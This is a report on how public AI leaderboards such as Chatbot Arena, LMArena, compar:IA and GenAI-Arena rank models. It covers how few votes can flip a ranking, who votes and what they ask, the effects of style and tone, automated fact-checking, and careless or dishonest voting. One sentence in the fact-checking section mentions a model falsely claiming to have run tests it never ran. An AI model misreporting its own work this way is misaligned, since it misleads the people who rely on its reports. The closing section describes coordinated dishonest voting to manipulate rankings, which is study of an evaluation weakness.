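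By August 2024 the site had collected just over 1,000 real votes, all from professors and graduate students in the field. They had been trained and told to give equal weight to how well an output matched the prompt and how good it looked. Their votes may well be more consistent than the public's, so they do not show how well four-way ranking would work with untrained visitors.

### Removing a handful of votes

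Even a ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

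In both of those battles, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. As with Elo, upsets like these have the most influence. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win.

Still, two votes can't move a well-tested model far. Suppose a model has 4,000 battles and typically a 75% chance of winning each one. Removing two losses in battles it had a 95% chance of winning would raise its score by less than half a point. The two GPT-4 versions must have had almost equal scores, so their fragile order is not surprising. On a leaderboard that shows the uncertainty, readers could already see that they shouldn't rely on that order.

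Confidence intervals do not remove the problem entirely. When Huang and colleagues ranked the models by their intervals, which allowed ties for first place, removing 29 votes changed which models tied for first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower model to overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the scores alone. For 22nd and 23rd place in the same Chatbot Arena data, it took 19 removals rather than two.

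These experiments deliberately select the most damaging votes, which random variation would almost never single out. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed a random 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials. In the other datasets they tested, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

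A few results can also determine the leader in rankings outside AI arenas. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in an NBA ranking. MT-Bench was much more stable, since changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully written questions may explain this. But MT-Bench compares only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also make their order harder to reverse, whatever the quality of the votes.

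The reported numbers of removals are upper limits on the minimum needed, because both studies use approximations to search for influential votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader by removing five votes from the same Chatbot Arena data where Huang and colleagues removed two. For WebDev Arena, which compares AI-built web pages, they removed 179 and 18 votes, respectively. Even when such a search finds no small group of votes that changes a ranking, one may still exist.

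Removing a whole model can change a ranking much more. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data and all its battles, which made up 6.2% of the votes. This moved 28 other models, one of them by ten places. The votes between the remaining models stayed the same, but the ranking lost many of the indirect comparisons that connected them. Singh and colleagues had shown with simulated votes that retiring models can distort a ranking, and this experiment shows that real rankings are sensitive to it too.

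## Who votes and what they ask for

An arena score is an average over everyone who voted and everything they asked, and the organisers do not fully control either. People choose whether to visit the site, and visitors mostly choose what to type. These two kinds of selection are separate, so a representative sample of the public could still submit mostly riddles, and a site that collects realistic work requests could be getting them only from programmers.

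A change in who votes or in what they ask for can reverse the order of two models, even if no voter changes their mind. Suppose model A wins 70% of its battles against model B when the prompt is about programming, and 40% when it is about anything else. If a share x of the prompts is about programming, A's overall share of wins is 0.7x + 0.4(1 − x), which is more than half only when x is greater than one third.

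| Programming prompts | A's share of wins | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 70% of the time on programming prompts and 40% of the time on other prompts. A then leads overall only if more than a third of the prompts are about programming. The arithmetic would be the same if everyone typed the same prompts, but programmers preferred A 70% of the time and other visitors 40%. Readers can't tell from the overall result alone whether it depends on the mix of prompts or the mix of voters.

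Collecting more votes does not help. With a million votes, half of them on programming, A would lead by 35 points with a margin of error below one point, but someone who rarely programs would still be better off with B.

A model's win rate can vary greatly between topics. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on poetry and 53% on film recommendations. On the Elo scale, these are leads of about 585, 120 and 23 points. With only 30 prompts, the film result could easily reflect an even split, and the judge came from the same company as the winner. GPT-4 led on every topic listed, so a different mix of these topics would change the size of its lead but not the order. A different mix could more easily reverse the order of models that are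 close overall, such as neighbours on a leaderboard.

An arena's score averages over a mix of questions that comes from its visitors and changes with them. A static benchmark also averages over a mix, which may be poorly chosen, but that mix stays the same and researchers can usually inspect it. A reader who cares about only some of the subjects can therefore recalculate the score for those.

### Who comes to the sites

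Chiang and colleagues expected most of Chatbot Arena's roughly 90,000 users to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and warned that this could bias the results. Jiang and colleagues doubt that GenAI-Arena's users represent the wider population, and say that a balance of cultures and professions is hard to achieve. They add that the large number of votes partly makes up for individual biases. This is true of biases that differ from voter to voter, but not of a preference that most voters share.

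It is hard to check who the voters are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the votes LMArena released in 2025 contain no demographic information. The only clue to a voter's background is the language of the prompt.

In January 2024, 77% of Chatbot Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. By mid-2025, Polish and Russian had overtaken Chinese. Khalaf and colleagues analysed votes on 23 models in the four most common languages and counted 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. Chinese has far more speakers than Polish, so the shares seem to depend more on where the site has become popular than on how many people speak each language.

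The researchers then looked for pairs of models that different language groups ranked in opposite orders. In one of the clearest cases, English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Polish, Russian and Chinese voters preferred Gemini. But this comparison used only 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese, and it was the most extreme of 253 possible pairs. Even if two models were equally good in every language, the English group would disagree with all three others about one time in eight by chance. Individual reversals like this are therefore weak evidence that speakers of these languages want different things.

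A single ranking can also put one model above another that usually beats it. In an invented example, Khalaf and colleagues describe three models and two groups of voters. English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others and model 2 to model 3, by 80% to 20% each time. Spanish speakers agree, except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. If Spanish speakers cast 60% of the votes, model 3 beats model 1 in 56% of their battles. But with equal numbers of battles between each pair, the Bradley–Terry model would put model 1 first and model 3 last, because model 3 loses 80% of its battles with model 2. The ranking would therefore mislead someone choosing between models 1 and 3 for these voters.

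### Arenas for one country

Some organisers have tried to reach different voters. Zheng and colleagues thought LMArena's users came overwhelmingly from the technical community and mostly wrote in English, so they promoted FlagEval-Arena on the Chinese social media platforms WeChat and Douyin. They collected tens of thousands of votes after its launch in September 2024.

Their ranking differed from those of arenas with a more technical audience. The Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English, did not reach the top group there or in LMArena's own ranking for Chinese prompts. This agreement between two sites with different visitors suggests that language mattered more for this result than the choice of site. However, this is only one family of models, and the opponents also differ, since FlagEval-Arena mainly compares models from Chinese companies.

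France has a state-run arena, compar:IA, which the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had received more than 250,000 votes and 300,000 visitors by February 2026. About 89% of its prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in an earlier public dataset from Chatbot Arena's organisers. Visitors do not need an account, and the site avoids technical terms so that people who know little about AI can take part.

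These visitors are still self-selected. Schools and universities use the site heavily, which may explain why science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics. Pix, a French online platform for digital skills, has also added compar:IA to its AI course, and the organisers expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site this way in 2026, five times as many people as had visited it by February. Adding the site to this course could therefore change the mix of voters more than anything in the site's first 16 months. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection and the mix of prompts affect the ranking, and call positions on it indicative rather than definitive.

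Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner. Before any adjustment for style, models from the French company Mistral ranked second and third out of 116. Formatting may help explain these ranks, not only French voters or Mistral's command of French. Both models format their answers heavily, and they fell to 15th and 24th when the researchers adjusted for formatting. Another Mistral model was the favourite of young Americans in a study of paid participants, which suggests that the company's appeal isn't limited to French voters.

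For about 19% of the votes in the French data, users chose which two models to compare. This adds another kind of selection, because people may pick models they already know or have just read about.

### Paid panels

Researchers can recruit voters instead of waiting for visitors. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow did this for HUMAINE, the study that included the young Americans, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). All three work for Prolific, which finds paid participants for research. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. The sample covered 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous models, then compared the models overall and on four specific qualities. The median conversation had six turns, compared with an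 average of 1.3 on Chatbot Arena.

Because the researchers knew each participant's background, they could weight the results to match census data, which an arena without this information can't do. In the example at the start of this section, suppose programmers cast half the votes but make up 10% of the population. Model A's unweighted share of wins is 55%. Weighting the two groups by their share of the population lowers it to 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%, which puts B ahead.

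Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best. Other positions depended more on who was voting. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger of these age groups and tenth in the older.

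Some of this movement is probably chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, which on its own gives a margin of error of at least 50 points. Petrova and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by combining information from all the groups, but they also found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, and small differences can move such models several places. Chance would also affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics, though, and those moved only about half as much, so the larger differences between age groups are probably real. If so, an arena with mostly young visitors could misrepresent what older people prefer.

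Weighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers measure. HUMAINE's weights do not include education, gender or income, and people who sign up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age. The study also covers only two countries.

A smaller panel is easier to instruct, but its results depend more on who is in it. K-Sort Arena's early votes came from trained academics, and Alibaba's AI Arena uses more than 200 evaluators. If the public were evenly divided between two image styles and each evaluator always voted for their own favorite, a panel of 200 would estimate that split with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or 25 rating points, however many votes each person cast.

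### What people type

Recruiting a representative panel does not ensure representative prompts. HUMAINE's participants could talk about whatever they liked, but they were talking because the study paid them to. Someone paid to chat may ask about a favourite sport, while the same person at work would paste in a broken spreadsheet formula. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8%.

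| Arena or panel | Voters | Most common types of request or topic |
|---|---|---|
| FlagEval-Arena | Chinese public, reached through social media | Information seeking 68%, writing 13%, programming 8% |
| compar:IA | Mostly French-speaking public, many in education | Science and technology 18%, education 14%, business and finance 10% |
| HUMAINE | Paid participants in the US and Britain | Information seeking 72%, personal advice 11%, project planning 3% |

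The rows are only roughly comparable, because FlagEval-Arena and HUMAINE sorted requests by type of task, while compar:IA sorted them by subject. Still, about a third of the votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 were in the software and IT category, while 8% of FlagEval-Arena's prompts were for programming. A difference that large would be enough to change which model came first in the example at the start.

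Chiang and colleagues examined the variety of Chatbot Arena's prompts by grouping them automatically. An AI model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. A clustering program then used these lists to sort prompts into 600 groups of at least 32, and GPT-4 Turbo named each group from ten examples. The largest group, on wordplay and phonetics, contained only 1% of the prompts, and most groups contained less than 0.5%.

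In the analysis, no single narrow topic dominated the site, but broad subjects may still have been unbalanced because the program split them into many groups. For example, web development, database queries, basic Python and programming games in Python are all separate groups. A subject spread over 200 small groups could make up a large share of the total without any one group being large.

A varied mix of prompts may still not match real use. "Operations and fleet management" made up 0.8% of the prompts, the same share as help with emails and letters. People probably need help with vehicle fleets less often than with correspondence, so a few heavy users may have written many of the fleet prompts. Chiang and colleagues warn that prompts from a public chat site may not reflect how businesses and specialists use these models.

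A better test would compare an arena's prompts with records from a service that people use every day. Zheng and colleagues make a loose comparison of this kind, reporting that the large share of information seeking and writing on their site agrees with Anthropic's analysis of what Chinese users do with its model Claude. This agreement supports the broad pattern but not the exact proportions.

Some prompts are barely requests. Chiang and colleagues looked for users with abnormal behaviour and found people who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered meaningless text. Removing repeated prompts limits the effect of the greetings but would miss random strings of letters, because each one is different.

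### Prompts that organisers would rather not publish

A more specific problem for image arenas is that many votes can be on sexual prompts. When Jiang and colleagues prepared GenAI-Arena's votes for publication as a dataset, they filtered the prompts with Llama Guard, an AI model that detects unsafe content. Only 1,700 of about 4,300 image generation votes remained. Sexual content accounted for 85.6% of the removed votes, or about 2,200, so roughly half of all the image votes in this collection were on prompts that the filter considered sexual.

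The filter removed far fewer votes for the other tasks. Image editing fell from 1,100 votes to 900, mostly because the filter classified prompts as describing violent crimes, and video fell from 1,200 to 1,100. A different filter flagged only 3% of requests on Chatbot Arena. The two filters may have different standards, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 60%.

The filter missed some unsuitable content. When the team later reviewed 350 votes from the published dataset, they skipped 17 for that reason. The filter may also have removed harmless prompts, such as requests for a classical nude or a scene from a crime novel.

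These removals affected the published dataset, not the leaderboard. If the leaderboard had a similar mix of prompts, its ranking partly measured how well each model drew sexual images. A model trained on data with nudity removed might lose many of those battles, even if it was excellent at everything else. A publisher looking for a model to illustrate children's books would learn more from the 1,700 remaining votes, although their margin of error would be about 1.6 times that of the full 4,300. Someone studying the overall preferences of the site's visitors would need the full set.

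### How the site itself changes the mix

Organisers influence the prompts even when people can type their own, for instance by supplying stored prompts, as GenAI-Arena does. French visitors to compar:IA can also pick suggested prompts, but Termignon and colleagues report that they do so for less than 6% of queries.

The battles inside ordinary chats, where prompts were harder and more often about programming, had a larger effect. Arena warned that models' scores might shift slightly as it added these votes. A model's score could therefore change even if the model and its existing voters' preferences stayed the same.

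The group of voters can also change after a model enters the ranking. In May 2026, Arena updated the score of OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and said the new score reflected its "full user base". This implies that the earlier score, published two weeks before, came from only some of its users.

### Rankings for particular kinds of prompts

One remedy is to publish several rankings. In November 2025, LMArena introduced eight occupational categories, including law and government, medicine and healthcare, business and finance, and mathematics. It added seven categories for text-to-image in February 2026, when it also began filtering out unclear image prompts, and added the same seven for image editing in July. Code Arena separates simple web pages from applications with many files. A lawyer can now consult the legal ranking instead of the overall one, in which a third of the votes are about software.

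The result depends on how the site sorts prompts. In October 2025, LMArena found that its coding category included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting symbols. It removed them, including from past data, which made the category smaller but more accurate.

Arena Expert, which also began in November 2025, selects prompts by how specific they are and how much reasoning they require. It includes 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for the older "Hard" category. Arena reports larger gaps between models on expert prompts, which makes the category useful for comparing the best models, since they may all answer easier questions well. But it leaves out the rest of what people ask, so it is no closer to typical use than the overall ranking.

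Both kinds of category select prompts rather than voters. A patient who pastes in a scan report has written a medical prompt, perhaps an expert-level one, but may not be able to tell which of two explanations is right. MedArena, which Khalaf and colleagues mention, is an arena for clinicians. This changes both who votes and what they ask, but leaves far fewer potential voters.

Readers can also combine category rankings to match their own use. Someone who uses a model for programming a fifth of the time could weight the programming results at 20% and the rest at 80%. In the opening example, this weighting would put B ahead even on a site where half the prompts were about programming. Each category must have enough votes for this to work, and each further division by subject, language or difficulty widens the margins of error.

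In 2025, members of the Chatbot Arena team published Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that predicts a ranking for each prompt instead of using fixed categories. They trained a language model on past votes to read a prompt and estimate every competitor's Bradley–Terry strength on it. A user could enter a week's worth of real requests and average the results. The method doesn't need many votes on each exact prompt, because it learns from votes on similar ones. But for an unusual request it has to rely on less similar prompts, so a ranking that looks precise may have little evidence behind it.

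Khalaf and colleagues suggest choosing a set of models instead of a single winner. Their method divides requests among the models so that the worst-served group of users does as well as possible. Using only the overall votes from LMArena, it gives every request to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it protects each language group, it divides requests among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held out for testing, protecting the groups raised the worst group's win rate and slightly lowered that of the best-served groups. This is better evidence of real differences between languages than the individual reversals, because a pattern due only to chance would be unlikely to reappear in new votes. The method suits a company that can offer several models, but an individual user can't use it to pick one.

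All of these remedies rely on votes that a site already has. Arena can rank models for Polish prompts because thousands of Polish speakers happened to visit, but when a language has only a few dozen votes, weighting and prediction cannot reliably show what its speakers would prefer. Finding out requires recruiting those speakers, as the French and Chinese arenas did for their own languages.

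## What a vote rewards, and which votes can be trusted

An arena records which output a voter preferred, but not why. One voter may have noticed a false claim in the losing answer, another may have liked the headings in the winning one, and a third may have clicked without reading either answer. All three votes count equally in the ranking.

### How often voters and experts agree

Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and asked experts (graduate students at Berkeley) to judge them again. The experts did not know which model had written which answer, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

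| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters and expert 1 agreed | Voters and expert 2 agreed | The experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues say that the experts disagreed mostly because some prompts have no right answer, and that voters agreed less with the experts mainly because the voters missed factual errors. This explanation fits the Llama battles, where the experts agreed with each other much more than with the voters. It fits the GPT-3.5 battles less well, because expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

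The percentages also look better than they are, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama, voters preferred it 81.2% of the time and expert 1 preferred it 89.4% of the time. If both had chosen at random but picked GPT-4 Turbo that often, they would have agreed in

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 75%

of battles, ignoring ties. They actually agreed in 73%. Battles between evenly matched models would have been a better test, because two people who pick at random there agree only half the time.

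The overall results are more reassuring, since voters and experts alike preferred GPT-4 Turbo to both opponents. Experts chose it in about 87% of battles on average, compared with 79% for voters. On the Elo scale, its lead over each opponent would be roughly 100 points larger with the experts' votes. If voters miss errors at random, the gaps between models shrink but the order stays the same. The order could change if voters are more forgiving of some models' errors than others', for example because those models write more confidently.

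Jiang and colleagues reviewed 350 image and video votes from GenAI-Arena. Of the 303 they could use, they considered 76% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 7% wrong. If 7% of all votes went to the wrong model, a true lead of 100 Elo points would appear as 85. But they had built the platform themselves, and it is easier to accept an existing vote as reasonable than to make the same choice independently.

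Careful people can also disagree. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged five aspects separately, including reasoning and writing style. The highest of the 20 agreement scores was 0.27 out of a possible 1, and five were below zero, meaning less agreement than expected by chance.

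An arena therefore can't identify careless votes from disagreement alone. Zhao and colleagues argue that divided votes on such questions are useful because they show that neither model has a clear advantage. Votes on these questions become a problem when they outnumber the rest and hide real differences between the models on other tasks.

### Length, formatting and tone

In summer 2024, some Chatbot Arena users wondered why a small model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to find out how much of this was due to presentation. The method adds four terms to the ranking regression, for the answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it compares answers A and B as

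(A − B) / (A + B)

This makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 words compared with one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 words compared with 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS then rescaled the features so their effects could be compared.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer that much longer gains about 43 points, enough to win 56% of battles between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

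The table shows how ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for all four features.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The leader kept its place, but the two small models fell a long way. Their high ranks had depended partly on long, heavily formatted answers.

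One objection to style control is that style is part of quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a long answer may be better because it explains more. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a model that shows its reasoning, which writes more and may also make fewer mistakes. If its longer answers win because they are correct, the regression still attributes some of those wins to length, so style control removes part of an advantage that had nothing to do with presentation.

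A randomised trial could separate the two effects by showing some voters an answer with its headings and lists, and others the same text without them. LMSYS planned trials of this kind. The 2024 analysis shows that longer answers won more often, but it doesn't show how often they won because of their length.

The objection is a good reason to publish both rankings. The ordinary ranking compares answers as users receive them, which is what matters to someone choosing a chatbot. The style-controlled ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This is more useful to a developer who plans to tell the model how to format its answers. Neither ranking measures whether the answers are correct.

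The effect of style also depends on the task. According to Arena, LMArena noticed in August 2025 that style had a different effect in search than in ordinary chat, and turned style control off by default on the search leaderboard while it investigated. The effect may also vary within the text arena, where a single correction covers everything from poems to legal questions.

In 2025 the Chatbot Arena team extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which later became central to a dispute over private testing, fell in the ranking. Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose.

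Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them as a joke. Adjusting for tone in those conversations would penalise the model that followed the request.

### What drives votes on images

There is much less evidence about what influences votes on images. Jiang and colleagues concluded from individual battles that GenAI-Arena's visitors consider several aspects of an output, but did not measure how much each one affects the vote.

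Their video ranking suggests that sharpness may help. The two models with the highest resolution, StableVideoDiffusion and CogVideoX-2B, came first and second of ten, and the one with the lowest, ModelScope, came ninth. But AnimateDiff and its faster version were 207 points apart even though both produce frames of 512 by 512 pixels, so resolution can't explain that gap. The sharper models may also have been better in other ways.

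Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, recorded the eye movements of 30 people as they made these choices. Each person chose one picture from each of 60 AI-generated pairs. As in an arena, participants saw the prompt above or beside the pictures and used their own criteria.

Participants took an average of 11 seconds per choice. They looked at the picture they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds. About a second before choosing, their gaze began to shift towards the picture they would pick. Where they looked first did not predict their choice, which suggests they did more than pick whichever picture first caught their eye. A statistical model that excluded the final glance predicted the choice from eye movements 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

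Participants had low confidence in about one choice in six. They looked back and forth between the pictures more often when they were unsure, and the number of switches distinguished confident choices from the rest with 66% accuracy. Response time alone gave 58% accuracy, and always guessing "not fully confident" would have given 55%. A website can time its voters but normally can't track their eyes, so it would struggle to identify unsure votes from response times.

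Papadopoulos and colleagues did not analyse which parts of a picture people looked at. They also excluded pairs with severe faults from the existing image collections they used. We therefore can't tell from their results whether arena voters notice a sixth finger or prefer an attractive picture that ignores part of the prompt.

### Adding a fact check to the votes

Few arena visitors would spend several minutes checking an answer, as the Berkeley students did. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking for its text and search leaderboards that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Readers have to switch it on.

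Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps only claims that someone could verify on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old", and drops opinions, such as how well the president is doing. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy is known.

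The average probability across an answer's claims measures its factual accuracy. If the averages for two answers are pA and pB, answer A's result in the factual comparison is

1 / (1 + e^(−(pA − pB)/T))

T is a constant that sets how much a given difference counts. Equal averages give 0.5 (a tie), and a larger advantage brings the result closer to 1.

When only one answer contains claims that the agents can check, the factual comparison is a tie if those claims are true overall, and that answer loses if they are false overall. A model therefore never loses the factual comparison by declining to answer, although it will probably lose votes. When neither answer contains such claims, only the vote counts.

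Arena then looks for the scores that best fit both kinds of result, by minimising

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factual results

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. The weight w is 0.25 on the leaderboard. At 0 the ranking would depend only on votes, and at 1 only on accuracy.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In the text arena, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the actual share may be lower, but voters must often choose between answers that contain mistakes. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions.

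Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on accuracy increases. Claude and Gemini models fall or keep their scores, while OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or keep theirs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall sharply.

That last result could occur even if voters don't prefer false answers. Arena found a weak positive correlation between popularity and accuracy, and when two measures are weakly related, the leaders on one are usually closer to average on the other. Combining the two therefore tends to lower the leaders' scores. The weak correlation also means that votes alone are a poor guide to which model is more accurate.

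The adjustment treats all claims alike, so a wrong middle initial in a biography counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. An answer with nine true claims and one false one loses the factual comparison to an answer with a single true claim, even if the longer answer is far more useful. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and presents the 25% weight as a compromise between accuracy and what people find helpful.

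The checks also miss false statements about the conversation, such as a model's claim to have run tests it never ran, and they depend on how well the AI agents judge evidence from the web. Still, fact checking addresses the worry about style more directly than style control does, because it lowers a model's score only when its claims are less likely to be true. Style control reduces the advantage of a well-formatted answer whether or not the answer contains errors.

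### How voters' standards change

Visitors who reject both answers are judging whether either is good enough, and that judgement can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that did not change during that period, such as dated versions that the provider no longer updates.

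The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Among 14 pairs with many battles in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The trend remained after controlling for the prompts' language and difficulty, and it also appeared between changes to the website. Voters with the same network address became stricter over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote, probably because people had become used to better models.

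Their preferences between the models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This supports the decision to have visitors compare outputs instead of grading them.

But stricter voters can still affect the scores if an arena counts rejections as ties. Suppose a model wins 80% of the votes that pick a winner, and all other votes reject both answers. If rejections rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes, the model's lead shrinks from 194 points to 173, even though it still wins 80% of the votes that pick a winner.

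The change was hard to see in the site's overall results because the models had improved as people's expectations rose. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in an arena as a reference. When they estimated each month's drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

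### Careless voters

Visitors who come mainly for the free models have little reason to vote carefully. Zhao and colleagues simulated careless voting by taking about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes and replacing a share of them with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models they examined moved five places in the ranking, one up and one down.

Random votes pull all models closer together, so on average they don't change the order. The two models probably moved because they had few votes and close neighbours, which made their ranks sensitive to which votes the simulation replaced. With more votes per model, the same share of random votes would cause less reshuffling. Nobody knows the real share, and Zhao and colleagues simply assumed 10%.

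Chatbot Arena's organisers developed a test for users with abnormal voting patterns. It compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models and calculates

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

A vote on a pair of models is 1 if the user prefers the second model and 0 if they prefer the first. If only 9 of the pair's 99 earlier votes favoured the second model, a new vote for that model gives p = (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.1. One such vote is unremarkable, since people's tastes differ, but a long series of them is suspicious.

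The test combines a user's votes with a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … )

If a user casts five votes in a row, each with p = 0.1, M is 23.0. At the stricter of the two settings that Chiang and colleagues report, the limit after five votes is about 21.2, so the site would flag this user. The site checks at five random points in the first 100 votes, which makes it harder for someone to behave well only when a check is due.

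The published formula always gives p = 1 for a vote for the first model in a pair, even if almost everyone else preferred the second. The test therefore detects surprising votes only when they favor the second model.

Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 25 abnormal users, who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 25 normal ones.

| Setting | Abnormal users flagged | Normal users flagged |
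|---|---|---|
| Strict (α = 0.1) | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Loose (α = 0.3) | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but this appears to be the share of flagged users who were abnormal, 13 of 14 at the strict setting. The test found only about half of the abnormal users because, according to the paper, the others behaved normally some of the time.

The share of flagged users who are abnormal would also be much lower on a real site, where most people are normal. If 20 of 1,000 users were abnormal, the strict setting would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 39 normal users, so about four out of five flagged users would be normal. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single false alarm among 25 people.

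On 17 September 2025, LMArena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, with the stated purpose of excluding people who vote arbitrarily. The announcement gives neither the threshold nor the number of votes removed, so outsiders can't calculate how many honest voters the filter excludes. Any filter that uses past votes as its standard could also exclude people with unusual but consistent tastes, such as someone who always prefers the shortest answer. Removing their votes would make the ranking look more settled by leaving out some of the disagreement.

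Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This would work only for users who have cast many votes. They also propose asking for a short written reason with each vote. That would discourage careless clicking, but the extra effort would also make some careful voters stop.

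### Dishonest votes and how to limit them

Enough dishonest votes can change an arena's ranking, a risk that fixed metrics avoid because they have no voters. Hiding the models' names offers only partial protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real Chatbot Arena votes, fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes were usually enough to move a leading model up or down one place. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took about 3,100.

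Models with many honest votes were generally harder to move in the ranking. The third-ranked model had 77,509 votes, and pushing it down one place took more than 3,000 dishonest votes. Low-ranked models had fewer votes and needed about 30% as many dishonest votes as the leaders to rise a few places.

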